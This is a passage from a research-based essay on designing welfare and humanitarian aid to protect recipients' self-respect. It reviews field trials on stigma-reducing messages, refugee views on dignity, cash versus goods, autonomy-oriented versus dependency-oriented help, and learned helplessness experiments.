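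Changing a leaflet is much cheaper than changing the rules. Lasky-Fink and Linos (2023), in *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, tried this with emergency help for tenants who had fallen behind on rent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people received plain information about the scheme. Others received the same information in wording meant to reduce stigma. They were told that struggling with rent was no one's fault and that the scheme existed to get eligible residents the help they deserved. In the terms of the threat-to-self-esteem model, this wording gave people an external explanation for needing help.

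The trials covered 117,073 addresses in two cities. In Austin, 2.7% of people who got the reworded email clicked through to the application page, compared with 2.0% of those who got the plain one. This 36% increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who clicked through may not have gone on to claim.

The Denver trial used postcards and tracked people through to submitted applications. Among households that got no postcard, 0.9% requested an application form, compared with 1.4% of those sent plain information and 1.6% of those sent the reworded postcard. Lasky-Fink and Linos report the difference between the two postcards as a rise of about 18% in requests. The details in *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, 2023) make that result look much less secure. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time.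 The increase in completed and submitted applications was 11%, which chance could explain even more easily (p = 0.34).

An online experiment with 622 people on low incomes supports the idea that the wording can reduce shame. Those who saw the reworded postcard scored 8% lower on internalised stigma than those who saw the plain one. They were not clearly less worried about other people's opinions or more likely to say they would apply. So the message may have eased recipients' shame a little without much affecting take-up, which would still make it worth including for the sake of their self-respect. Nobody measured whether the relief lasted beyond the survey.

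A much larger trial found no benefit from similar wording. Lasky-Fink sent messages about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, to 275,977 students who had probably just become eligible. A simpler email raised applications from 2.7% to 2.9%. Adding that the pandemic had hit many students hard and that "it's okay to need help" did not raise them further. Across emails and postcards together, 3.8% of students who got the kinder wording applied, against 3.9% of those who got only the simplified message. The trial was large enough to rule out anything like an 18% gain. Sending a postcard as well as an email raised applications from 2.9% to 4.9%.

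Students may have felt little shame about a benefit that had only just opened to them, or the wording may have failed to reduce their shame. Lasky-Fink did not measure stigma in this trial, and so could not tell which explanation was right.

Another approach is to correct people's beliefs about what others think. UCLA Anderson Review's *Research on Food Assistance Attitudes Shows People Overestimate Stigma Around Welfare* describes experiments by Alice Lee-Yoon and colleagues (2025). On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own disdain for people eligible for SNAP at 1.95 on average, but guessed that the general public's was 3.05. Some of that gap may come from people understating their own disdain. Still, after reading an article about how favourable opinion really was, members of the public perceived less stigma and were more willing, hypothetically, to apply (5.98, against 5.62).

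The researchers then repeated the test with nearly 1,600 Californians who were eligible for food assistance but did not receive it. The article again reduced the stigma they perceived, but it did not make them more willing to apply. This result is the most informative of the set because these were the people a campaign would need to persuade, and the article did change the belief it was aimed at. Their own shame may have held them back, as the survey by Lasky-Fink and colleagues suggests, or the application form may have put them off.

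Messages about stigma can also backfire. Osman and Speer (2024), in *Stigma and take‐up of labour market assistance*, ran two field experiments with messages meant to ease people's worries about how others see entry-level jobs. On average, the messages had little effect on whether people took up help with finding work. They worked better for people who were older, wealthier or already employed, but only reminded others of the stigma. A leaflet that begins by telling people not to be ashamed may introduce some of them to the idea that they should be.

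### Universal or targeted provision

If messages do so little, a designer who wants to spare recipients shame has to look at the eligibility rule. The evidence favours broad eligibility. Recipients are more open about a benefit that many of their neighbours receive, and people attach less stigma to a programme with a higher income limit. When everyone receives a payment, receiving it does not mark anyone as poor.

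The difference in cost between a universal benefit and a means-tested one is smaller than it looks, because the government can recover the payments to better-off households through tax. In an invented country of 100 households, ten are poor and need £100 a week each. A means-tested benefit costs £1,000 a week if all ten claim. Paying everyone costs £10,000, but if the government also raises taxes on the other 90 households by £100 a week each, it gets £9,000 back and the net cost is again £1,000. The tax office now applies the means test, to people who are paying in rather than to people asking for help. If three of the poor households would have been too ashamed to claim, the universal payment reaches them as well. The government does have to persuade 90 households to accept higher taxes, and either arrangement may affect how much people work.

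Some economists have defended stigma as a way to keep out people who do not need help. Finkelstein illustrates the argument with a transfer worth 100 units of well-being to its intended recipients and 10 to impostors. A burden that takes 10 units from every applicant would deter the impostors and leave the intended recipients 90 units better off. But each recipient still loses 10 units, and if the burden is shame, the scheme damages self-respect by design. The screening also fails if the burden is heavier for people in need. When the disability offices closed, people with less education were disproportionately likely to stop applying.

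Lasky-Fink and colleagues found that people with a lower opinion of recipients were more willing to impose work and documentation requirements (0.40 SD more for each SD of societal stigma) and less willing to spend on the poor. This is a correlation, but it suggests how a targeted programme could get worse over time, as contempt for its recipients leads voters to support more requirements.

Universal eligibility doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the money. Currie found low take-up even in programmes without a means test, and automatic enrolment raised it. Ko and Moffitt observe that benefits run through the tax system, such as child benefits in Canada and Britain, usually reach more people than those that people must apply for at a local office. They suggest that such benefits may also carry less stigma, but the effect of lower stigma is hard to separate from that of easier claiming.

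A government that cannot afford to pay everyone can still set the income limit high enough to include many people in work, find those who qualify from tax records, and pay them without waiting for a claim. Recipients would not have to queue or be interviewed, but they would still know that they were paid because their income was low, and some would think less of themselves for it. Receiving a universal payment would not mark someone as having a low income, but people who had nothing else to live on would still know that their neighbours had wages as well.

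## Deciding what aid to give and in what manner

People who have fled war or disaster often live on aid for years with little income of their own, so they know a good deal about which kinds of aid are degrading. The Humanitarian Policy Group, a research team at the Overseas Development Institute in London, spent two years asking them about this. *Dignity and humanitarian action in displacement* (Mosel and Holloway, 2019) summarises the results.

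The research comprised six studies, covering Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Syrians in Lebanon, South Sudanese in Uganda and Egypt, and displaced people within Afghanistan, Colombia and the Philippines. Researchers interviewed 247 displaced people individually, held 36 group discussions and spoke to 100 aid workers. They interviewed 76 displaced people in the Philippines but only six each in Afghanistan and Colombia, so findings from all six studies rest partly on very small samples.

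### What displaced people mean by dignity

The interviewers used local words for dignity, such as *karama* in Arabic. None of these words means exactly "self-respect", but people in all six studies connected dignity with being treated respectfully and with providing for themselves. Being treated respectfully is close to a sense of equal standing, while providing for themselves has more to do with having aims worth pursuing, since supporting a family was many people's main aim.

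The Rohingya are a Muslim minority, most of whom fled an army campaign in Myanmar in 2017. They understood dignity as mutual respect within the community, freedom to practise their religion (including *purdah*, the veiling and seclusion of women) and earning a living. Many said they had felt both most and least dignified when they crossed the border and Bangladeshis met them with help. Somebody had recognised their struggle, but they also realised they could no longer look after their families. The threat-to-self-esteem model describes this kind of mixed message.

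Grandi, Mansour and Holloway (2018), in *Dignity and displaced Syrians in Lebanon*, report on interviews and discussions with 126 refugees, who described dignity in terms of rights, respect and independence. Only a quarter of those interviewed individually mentioned aid agencies when answering general questions about dignity. They talked more about soldiers, landlords, employers and neighbours. When one man went to renew his residency papers, a soldier looked at his expired identity card and hit him. An aid agency could do little about such treatment, however respectfully it gave aid.

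Syrian refugees in Lebanon did not think the aid effort was dignified, although aid workers there understood dignity much as they did. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh felt that the aid effort put their dignity first, although aid workers there had rather different ideas about it. Mosel and Holloway attribute this largely to the fact that many Syrians had lost a better life, while the Rohingya had escaped persecution. Recipients may therefore rate a mediocre scheme highly because they were treated much worse before.

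### Queues, photographs and unexplained choices

When people discussed aid itself, they emphasized how agencies gave it more than what they gave. Queues came up in every study. Several Rohingya described shouting and beatings with sticks in the queues, and South Sudanese women felt humiliated receiving hygiene kits in front of men waiting for food. In the Philippines, many people who needed help were too proud to queue. People in three of the countries suggested home delivery.

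Aid workers in Lebanon said that refugees found it humiliating when staff and their guests photographed or filmed them. In Colombia, displaced people resented the visible wealth of international staff, and one said, "We live like this to make them eat well and stay in hotels."

Refugees were confused and resentful when aid organisations did not explain how they chose recipients. In 2017 only 17% of displaced Syrians in Lebanon received cash from the UN refugee agency, although nearly 70% of those registered were eligible. The agency told people by text message when their aid would start or stop. Aid organisations were reluctant to share their criteria, partly because they feared fraud, and many Syrians concluded that selection was a matter of luck. Rohingya refugees accepted that a family twice as large should get twice as much food, but did not accept that it should also get an extra lantern.

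People can accept being chosen by chance if the draw is held in public. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, paid $1,000 to every registered household in a Ugandan refugee settlement and to about 5,000 Ugandan households nearby. IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community* reports that the charity set the order of enrolment by public lottery, and that even people with late places were satisfied. This was an easier case than Lebanon, because the lottery decided only when people would join the scheme, not whether they would.

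IDinsight's *Dignity and Cash* summarises 61 interviews about a charity's cash scheme with South Sudanese refugees and Ugandans in the same area. Most thought the scheme was fair and the charity respectful, though they wanted a better explanation of its choices, particularly of which Ugandans it had selected. Staff visited homes and held public meetings, which recipients said made them feel valued and listened to. In Lebanon, some Syrians found it undignified just to receive a text message, because they felt a UN agency could not understand their situation without seeing it.

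It is less clear how much small courtesies matter. The Ugandan interviewees appreciated greetings and polite language, but IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022) says that using people's names and letting them choose an appointment time probably make little difference to their experience. Recipients may like being greeted without feeling any differently about the scheme as a whole.

Mosel and Holloway found that recipients in Lebanon and Bangladesh often could not tell local organisations from international ones and cared more about how individual staff behaved. They had expected local organisations to give aid in a more dignified way, but some Rohingya found Bangladeshi staff especially contemptuous. The contents of the aid mattered mainly when they were culturally offensive. Agencies in Bangladesh gave Rohingya women pieces of white cloth that looked like burial shrouds, and food parcels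 for Muslims in the Philippines contained tinned pork.

### How far to trust the answers

People who depend on aid have good reason to be careful about what they tell researchers. The Ugandan interviews were part of an evaluation of GiveDirectly's programme, so some recipients may have thought that criticism would put future help at risk. In Lebanon, the UN refugee agency organised three of the group interviews. About a dozen Syrians declined to take part, some because they felt they had "no dignity left to speak about", so the study may have missed some of the people whose self-respect had suffered most.

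Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, ran into the same problem when they offered aid to 500 people in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. The organisation that handed out the aid also asked recipients how the offer had made them feel about themselves. Only seven of the 481 who answered used words such as "ashamed" or "embarrassed". Kassirer and colleagues suspect that people held back, but perhaps few of them felt ashamed.

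Complaints are therefore usually more credible than praise. People may also exaggerate their hardship to get more help, but this would not explain why they object to a queue or a text message.

Surveys reach more people, but their questions are blunter. Mosel and Holloway cite a 2017 survey in Lebanon in which 46% of respondents agreed that cash transfers were neither fair nor transparent. They also cite a 2018 review of humanitarian work that found people were more than three times as likely to report respectful and dignified treatment if agencies had consulted them or let them give feedback. Consultation may be the cause, but agencies that consult people may also treat them better in other ways. Disrespect also occurs outside aid. IDinsight cites surveys of the general public in 34 African countries, and in 13 of them more than half of people did not feel respected by public officials.

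### Cash or goods

IDinsight also says there is good evidence that cash is more respectful than goods. When researchers asked 38 Syrians in Lebanon, 37 preferred cash. With cash, they could decide what to buy, pay their rent and debts, and avoid standing in a queue.

Other groups were less sure about cash. Displaced Colombians had to queue for up to 12 hours to register for and collect cash, which removed the privacy that Syrians valued. People in the Philippines preferred cash for food but building materials for repairs, because officials might steal the cash. Rohingya who had been in the camps for more than ten years preferred goods, which they considered more reliable. The Ugandan interviewees tended to prefer cash, but some refugees wanted goods.

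Americans who compared imaginary welfare programmes found unrestricted cash slightly more shameful than goods. One possible reason for the conflict is that real recipients would see the aid differently from people who only imagined it.

The experiment in Kibera casts doubt on this, because some people with real aid at stake also reacted better to food. Kassirer and colleagues randomly offered people either a basket of food worth 600 shillings (about $5, or two days' income) or the same amount in cash to buy food. Of those offered food, 87.6% collected it, compared with 79.6% of those offered cash. When describing how the offer made them feel, 59% of the food group used words such as "cared for" or "respected", compared with 49% of the cash group.

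But shame may not explain why fewer people collected the cash. Nobody knew in advance how much the aid was worth. People could picture flour, sugar and cooking oil, but those offered money may have expected too little to justify the trip. Everyone also had to collect the aid in person, so cash lost one of its main advantages. And each participant knew of only one kind of aid, whereas the Syrians were comparing two.

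Kassirer and colleagues' American experiments count against another explanation, that cash feels more shameful as welfare than in a crisis, when people can blame a war or an earthquake for their need. Participants imagined being at risk of going hungry because of COVID-19, which was plainly not their fault, and still expected to feel more ashamed of money from a charity than of food. Cultural differences do not explain much either, since people in Kenya and the United States both reacted better to food from a charity.

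What did matter was who gave the aid. In the last of these experiments, 764 Americans imagined receiving food or money from either a charity or the government. Their average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Imagined offer | Willing to accept | Ashamed, embarrassed etc. | Cared for, respected etc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 | 4.99 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 | 4.66 |
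| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 | 4.37 |
| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

Money from the government caused the least shame, although it also made people feel least cared for. Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people associate money with exchange. Taxpayers can regard a government payment as a return on the taxes they have paid, but they have given the charity nothing. In *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel*, Ekeland (2021) found something similar in a South African township. Food parcels from a local project made residents anxious about public humiliation and debt, which dependence on the government did not always do.

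This account does not fully resolve the conflict between the findings. The Syrians wanted the UN's cash even though they had paid no taxes to it. The account also does not explain why Americans in the earlier survey found cash programmes more shameful, but that difference was small and may not matter much.

The conflict partly disappears if wanting cash is separate from feeling unashamed of it. A refugee who can't pay rent with flour may prefer cash but still dislike having to accept it. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes a trial in Kenya that supports separating the two. Researchers measured how much people valued a farming or poultry programme relative to cash, then randomly gave them either the programme or its cost in cash. Getting the option they valued more made no discernible difference to people's psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy, and the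 trial was precise enough to rule out any sizeable effect.

A designer has good practical reasons to offer cash where shops are well stocked and officials are honest, but should not assume cash will protect recipients' self-respect. Paying it privately and explaining who qualifies probably matter more to self-respect than the choice of cash.

### The same cash with three messages

Thomas, Otis, Abraham, Markus and Walton tested whether the way a giver describes cash changes how recipients feel about it. In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), they report an experiment with 565 people in two poor settlements in Nairobi. Everyone received 400 shillings by mobile phone, about two days' wages, and heard one of three messages about its purpose. Abraham (2017), in *More Than Money*, the trial's public registration, sets out the wording:

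| Message | People | Purpose of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 189 | Helping "the poor" meet basic needs such as food, rent and debts |
| Individual empowerment | 174 | Letting people pursue personal goals and become self-reliant |
| Community empowerment | 202 | Letting people improve their own lives and contribute to those of people they care about |

Recipients heard the message twice and then answered questions that reinforced it. The poverty group talked about their needs, and the other groups talked about their goals. Afterwards, both empowerment groups had more confidence in their abilities than the poverty group and expected to rise further in society. Only the community group reported significantly less stigma. Its members were also more likely to choose business-skills videos when they picked two clips from a list that was mostly entertainment.

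According to Stanford University's *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), Thomas thinks the community message worked because people in these crowded settlements can do well only if those around them do. But recipients also heard in that message that they had something to give. On Stark's reading of Rawls, this alone could support their self-respect, whatever their culture.

Everyone heard one of the three messages, so the experiment cannot show whether talk of poverty increased stigma or talk of community reduced it. The researchers planned a sample that would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the individual message. They also measured people's reactions in the same session as a small, one-off gift, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would react to hearing the same message every month for years.

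A later experiment in Niger tested a similar idea over a longer period, though it was not a replication of the Kenyan one. In *How Culturally Wise Psychological Interventions Help Reduce Poverty*, Thomas, Premand and colleagues (2024) studied 2,628 women already in a programme of cash payments and training. One group watched a short video of a woman succeeding through her own initiative, then planned personal goals. A second group watched her succeed by cooperating with her family and village, then planned goals that would also benefit other people. A third group did neither.

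A year later, the cooperative version had improved an index of food security and business outcomes by 0.12 SD. The individual version's effect was 0.07 SD, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two was not statistically significant either, so these results don't establish that the cooperative version worked better. Both versions had improved women's beliefs about themselves and their future by about the same amount (0.12 and 0.13 SD).

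In Kenya, the researchers also asked small groups of recipients which message would best motivate their community to build skills. The groups' predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments did, so a charity can test its wording cheaply by asking a few recipients first. The choice of wording is also unlikely to affect donations much, because 1,400 potential donors were willing to give about the same amount whichever message they heard.

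## Deciding whether to solve the problem or teach the recipient

The Kenyan experiment varied only the message about the money. A designer can also vary how much of the problem the help solves.

Suppose a courier doesn't know how to mend a puncture in his bicycle tyre. If a neighbour mends it for him, he will need help again after the next puncture. Arie Nadler, one of the psychologists behind the threat-to-self-esteem model, calls providing a full solution like this dependency-oriented help. If the neighbour instead gives him a repair kit and shows him how to use it, he can mend the next puncture himself. Nadler calls this autonomy-oriented help.

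These labels describe the help, not its effect on the recipient. Mending the courier's tyre once doesn't make him dependent on anyone. Autonomy-oriented help doesn't have to involve teaching either, since a courier who already knows how to mend punctures may only lack the money for patches. On Nadler's account, what matters is whether the help suggests that the recipient can manage, as a tool or a hint does, or that he could not have, as a full solution does.

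### Help between unequal groups

Nadler's *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* applies this distinction to groups of unequal status, such as a majority and a minority. A stronger group can keep its position by giving full solutions, because the weaker group keeps needing them and never gains the skills to catch up. If the weaker group accepts, it tacitly acknowledges its lower rank. It can contest that rank by refusing help or accepting only help that makes it more independent. Nadler recognizes that some help between groups comes from sympathy rather than a struggle over status, and the model applies only when people have their groups in mind.

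The weaker group's response depends partly on whether people expect the difference in status to last and think it deserved. If they do, nobody is trying to change it, and the weaker group readily accepts full solutions. If the difference seems temporary or unjust, the weaker group wants equality, and depending on the other group gets in the way of that. The response also depends on how strongly recipients identify with their group. Someone who cares little about being a pupil at a particular school has little to lose by accepting help from a better one.

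*Inter-Group Helping as Status Organizing Processes* (Nadler, Halabi and Harpaz-Gorodeisky, 2007) describes joint projects that Israelis and Palestinians began after the 1993 Oslo agreements. Palestinians often resented relying on Israeli know-how, and Israelis were baffled and offended when Palestinians refused their help. This fits the model, though the conflict gave Palestinians other reasons to refuse.

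### Pupils who refused the answers

*Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (Nadler and Halabi, 2006) reports four experiments that tested the model. In the first, 67 Israeli students took a bogus test that supposedly showed they belonged to a type of person with weaker reasoning ability. Some heard that a person's type stays the same from test to test, and others heard that it can change. The students then struggled with 20 anagrams. Some received a note, supposedly from a partner of the better type, that offered help and gave four of the answers.

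Among students who thought their type could change, those who got the note rated their mood at 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.10 for those who didn't. The note made much less difference among students who thought their type was fixed (4.58 compared with 4.80). Three of the students who got the note and thought their type could change wrote back, all with some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself."

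The second experiment used real groups. Seventy-one Arab pupils in Israel read that Arab students scored lower than Jewish students on university entrance tests. Some read that the gap was constant, and others that it was narrowing. A man who introduced himself as either Jewish or Arab then discreetly pointed to the answers to four hard problems. When he said he was Jewish, pupils who had read that the gap was narrowing felt worse than those who had read that it was constant (4.26, against 5.48). What they had read made little difference when he said he was Arab.

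In the third experiment, half of 64 Arab pupils first read about Arab contributions to medicine, mathematics and the arts, which made them identify more strongly as Arabs. These pupils felt worse after help from a Jewish helper than from an Arab one (4.34 against 5.39), while the others felt about the same with either. However, this difference between the two groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

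All of this help consisted of answers that nobody had asked for. The fourth experiment let 56 pupils choose. They heard that a prestigious school in Haifa did better than theirs, and that the gap was either constant or narrowing. Half of them also read an article praising their own school. Each pupil then failed to solve three arithmetic problems, which were in fact insoluble, and for each one could ask a pupil from the other school for a hint, for the answer or for nothing. This table shows how many times, out of three, the average pupil made each choice (the figures for hints are what the other two leave over):

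| What pupils read | No help | Hint | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of their school, gap narrowing | 1.31 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Praise of their school, gap constant | 0.36 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Neutral article, gap narrowing | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Neutral article, gap constant | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

About 14 pupils were proud of their school and thought it was catching up. None of them asked for an answer, but they accepted hints on more than half the problems.

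The pattern fits the model, but the effects are suspiciously large. Among people who got help from the higher-status group in the first two experiments, those who thought the gap could close felt worse than the rest by about 1.7 and 1.4 SD. The gift studies by Sandstrom and colleagues found far smaller effects on feelings such as embarrassment. Nadler and Halabi had 14 to 18 people in each group, so they were as likely to overestimate effects as the psychologists of the 1970s. For the first experiment, they report a p-value below 0.05 for whether the note did more harm when status could change, but the published statistic corresponds to about 0.056. They also varied only whether the gap seemed stable, so they did not test the part of the model about legitimacy.

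Mood is also a poor measure of self-respect. An earlier experiment that Nadler and colleagues describe measured something closer to it. Arab Israelis who received help from a Jewish helper reported lower personal self-worth, and felt less worthy as Arabs, than those who did not. Help from another Arab did not have this effect.

### Why helpers give full solutions

Someone who runs a scheme also needs to know why helpers choose one kind of help over the other. *Defensive Helping* (Nadler, Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Ben-David, 2009) reports three experiments with 255 Israeli pupils on how people protect their own group's position by helping the group that threatens it. Pupils from a higher-status school tended to give full solutions to pupils from a weaker school when they thought that school was catching up. When reminded of an identity that both schools shared, they chose autonomy-oriented help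 instead.

The 2007 chapter gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Pupils who had read praise of their own school gave an average of 3.5 full solutions when the gap was narrowing and 1.8 when it was stable, while the hints they gave fell from 3.2 to 1.8. Pupils who had read praise of all the schools in the region gave few full solutions in either case (1.0 and 0.5). In another of the chapter's experiments, pupils who identified strongly with their school gave a threatening school as much help on easy problems as on hard ones, which suggests they were not responding to need.

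It is unclear whether appealing to a shared identity would improve how a charity's staff help people. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* found that people who identified more strongly as global citizens were more inclined to give migrants dependency-oriented help, although a scenario-based measure showed no clear link. The finding is only a correlation, but a sense of common humanity may make people want to do more for others without making them want to teach.

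Helpers can also give full solutions simply because they expect little of the recipient. Flynn (2014) summarises four experiments by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai. In one, people working online gave guidance to partners they expected to do well and answers to those they expected to do badly. In others, participants saw a request for help as a sign of motivation when it came from someone of high status, and as a sign of weakness when it came from someone of low status. A caseworker with no wish to dominate anyone might therefore fill in a poor claimant's form but explain the form to a richer one.

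Claimants can partly correct this by asking to be taught. When a poor student in a video asked to be taught the mathematics she needed, observers thought better of her than of a wealthy student who made the same request. But a scheme should not rely on recipients to ask for an explanation. A manager could have staff offer everyone both an explanation and a completed form, then check whether poorer claimants still get fewer explanations.

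### Suspicion and kindness

Nadler co-wrote all the experimental studies of stability and defensive helping described here, and the participants were Israeli students and school pupils. Relations between Jews and Arabs in Israel may also make help more threatening there than elsewhere. Researchers in other countries have found evidence for parts of the model. In the Netherlands, for example, *Demonstrating knowledge* reports that members of low-status groups sometimes help other groups in order to show what their own group knows.

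In *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked what recipients think of the helper's motives. In their first experiment, 120 Chinese adults read that an imaginary country had helped China's technological development. Some read that it mostly licensed technology and trained scientists, and others that it mostly sent finished products and components. Those who read about products were more likely to think the country wanted to preserve its own status, and less likely to think it altruistic. They also rated it less warm (3.58, against 5.30, on a scale from 1 to 7).

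In a third experiment, with 244 people, the kind of help affected how warm the helper seemed when the help concerned computer chips but not olive oil. People who saw the helper as less warm were also less willing to accept its help. Shi and colleagues infer that recipients may be most suspicious of full solutions when they need help most. But chips are a sensitive subject in China, and participants judging a foreign country's policy did not risk going without anything themselves.

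Tan, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 350 Chinese employees for *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish*. Employees whose colleagues tended to hand them solutions worried slightly more, two weeks later, about how they came across, but this association was clear only among those who thought their colleagues meant well. Tan and colleagues suggest that people can dismiss the low opinion implied by a selfish helper's solution, but tend to believe it when the helper has their interests at heart. A survey cannot show that the help caused the worry. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a full solution is harmless when the recipient trusts the helper's motives.

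### Recipients who accept without complaint

If Nadler's model is right, recipients accept full solutions most readily when they think their lower status is permanent. The recipients of a scheme with high take-up and few complaints might therefore have given up on equality.

Calm acceptance can also be harmless. The students who thought their type was fixed had first heard of it that day, so they had hardly resigned themselves to a lower place in society. The note may not have bothered them. It is more worrying if an Arab pupil accepts help calmly because he thinks Arabs will always be behind, since people can lose their sense of equal standing without feeling distressed. Nadler and Halabi did not ask pupils whether they considered themselves equal to the helper, so we can't tell these cases apart from their results.

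Satisfaction ratings can miss differences in how empowered recipients feel. For *Empowering the poor* (2018), Alvarez, van Leeuwen and colleagues interviewed 154 aid recipients in very poor indigenous villages in Panama. Half received $100 in cash every two months, and half received vouchers of the same value for food and household goods. The researchers consider cash more autonomy-oriented because recipients decide how to use it. Both groups were very satisfied, with an average of 4.61 out of 5 and no significant difference between them. But cash recipients felt more empowered, meaning more able to influence their own lives (3.57 versus 3.16).

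The government randomly chose which communities got cash, but the researchers compared only one region of each kind, so other local differences may explain the result. Recipients who had attended training also felt more empowered than those who had not (3.73 versus 3.20), though confident people may have been more likely to attend. Still, anyone who asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that the two forms of aid were equally good for recipients.

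### When teaching is unwelcome

A courier with a flat tyre who is due at work in ten minutes needs someone to mend it rather than teach them how. Chernyak-Hai, Heller and colleagues (2023) make an exception for urgent need in the title of their study of how help affects people's support for the helper as a leader, *Give them a fishing rod, if it is not urgent*. Alvarez and colleagues similarly recommend relief during a crisis and a move towards training and investment once it has passed.

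Recipients may also not want the skill. Education Week (2011) describes a trial of a computer tutor in which pupils who clicked the help button went straight through to the final answer 70% of the time, or 48% with a version that coached them in using hints. A claimant who will fill in a particular form only once has even less reason to sit through a lesson than these pupils, who were at school to learn.

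Teaching can be insulting too. If the courier knows how to mend a puncture but can't afford patches, offering him a lesson implies that he doesn't know how. Charities have a financial reason to make this mistake. Hasford (2023), in *Donors give more when asked to help people get back on their feet*, reports that appeals promising to make people self-sufficient raise more than appeals to meet immediate needs. A charity could end up running courses that donors like more than the people who attend them do.

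When a full solution is the sensible choice, the helper can still make it less demeaning. Tan and colleagues suggest telling recipients they can ask for an explanation afterwards. *Give a Man a Fish or Teach a Man to Fish* argues that a solution from a team leader or an expert should hurt less than one from a peer, because recipients already expect leaders and experts to know more. Evidence of the recipient's own ability may also help. In experiments Nadler describes, women who learned that they had become leaders because of their sex chose easier tasks than women appointed on merit, unless they also received good reports of their qualifications.

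Some needs can't be met by teaching. A woman whose legs are paralysed cannot learn to lift herself out of bed if her arms are too weak, and will need the same help tomorrow. Her carer can still let her do what she can for herself.

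## Deciding how much care to give and whether it is noticed

A woman who cannot get out of bed alone may still be able to wash her face and button her blouse. Her carer can do both faster and probably will on a busy morning. Whoever runs the service has to decide how much the carer should do and whether it matters that the woman notices all the help she gets.

People who warn against giving too much care often cite learned helplessness, the passivity that follows bad events a person or animal could not control. The evidence for it began with experiments that gave dogs electric shocks, so a designer should check how much of it applies to care such as providing meals and clean bedding.

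### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 shocks. The next day they put each dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. They compared three groups of eight dogs:

| Experience in the harness | Dogs that failed to escape the box on at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 |
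|---|---|---|
| Could stop each shock by pressing a panel | 0 | 2.63 |
| Same amount of shock, but the panel did nothing | 6 | 7.25 |
| No harness and no shocks | 1 | 2.25 |

The first two groups received the same amount of shock, so the shocks alone cannot explain why only one of them gave up. In a second experiment, dogs that first learned to escape from the box did not become passive after they received uncontrollable shocks.

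Seligman and Maier went on to define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if

P(outcome if it acts) ≠ P(outcome if it does not act)

Suppose a nurse comes within five minutes 90% of the time when a resident rings her bell, and 20% of the time when the resident doesn't ring. The resident has a good deal of control over whether the nurse comes. If the nurse follows a fixed round and ignores the bell, both figures might be 30%, and the resident has no control. By this definition, a monthly payment that arrives whatever the recipient does is also uncontrollable, although the recipient controls how to spend it.

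The effect appeared in people too. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave students either an unpleasant tone they could not stop or problems they could not solve. Either experience made the students worse at escaping a later tone and at solving anagrams.

### The theory turned round

Maier and Seligman now think that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals can learn that they have control. In 2016, they said they had been wrong to interpret their results as showing that animals became passive because they learned they had no control.

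*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, mostly from rats. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animal fearful and passive. If the rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and weakens the brainstem response. When researchers silenced that part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn the wheel but later became as passive as rats without control. Rats without control later escaped normally if researchers had activated the same part of the cortex.

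The new account also explains some results that had puzzled Maier and Seligman. The passivity usually lasts only two or three days, which is surprisingly short if the animal has learned that it is generally powerless. Having had control protects animals for much longer. Adolescent rats that learned to stop shocks were still protected as adults, 56 days later.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a Chinese commentary on the reversal, argues that there is not yet enough evidence to rule out the original theory. In rats, control protected males but not females, which learned to turn the wheel as a habit and did not engage the brain circuit that detects control. Baratta and colleagues do not know whether men and women differ in this way.

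There is some evidence that control can undo passivity in people. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people tried less often to avoid unpleasant sounds after repeatedly hearing sounds they could not control. When they then had control in a new setting, they started trying again.

The two theories have different implications for design. If passivity is learned, it may be enough to spare recipients any experience of powerlessness. But if people learn control, they need chances to see their own actions change something. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of research on homes for vulnerable people, applies the second idea to buildings. A thermostat that tenants can adjust would give them such a chance, as long as it actually changes the room's temperature.

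In rats, activating the control circuit gave lasting protection only if something unpleasant was happening at the time. Baratta and colleagues speculate from this that a person who experiences only good events might never become resilient to bad ones, which would be a concern for anyone planning a life free of hardship. That is a large extrapolation from shocks to a rat's tail, and none of these experiments measured anything like a sense of equal standing. The experiments are relevant to the other half of self-respect, having aims one thinks worth pursuing, because a person who has stopped trying is not pursuing any.

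### Free food and laziness

Learned helplessness is a theory about bad events, while most provision consists of good things. Maier and Seligman originally expected free food to have the same effect as inescapable shock, because an animal that is fed whatever it does could also learn that its actions make no difference. When psychologists tested this in pigeons in 1972, birds that had received free grain were slower to learn to peck a key for food than birds that had pressed a treadle to get grain. The psychologists called this "learned laziness".

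Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck soon cast doubt on the name. In their experiment, earlier experience hardly affected how quickly pigeons learned to peck. Pigeons that had received free food ended up pecking less than untrained ones, but so did pigeons that had worked for food on a treadle and still had the treadle in front of them. The researchers attributed the reduced pecking to competition from the birds' old habits rather than to laziness.

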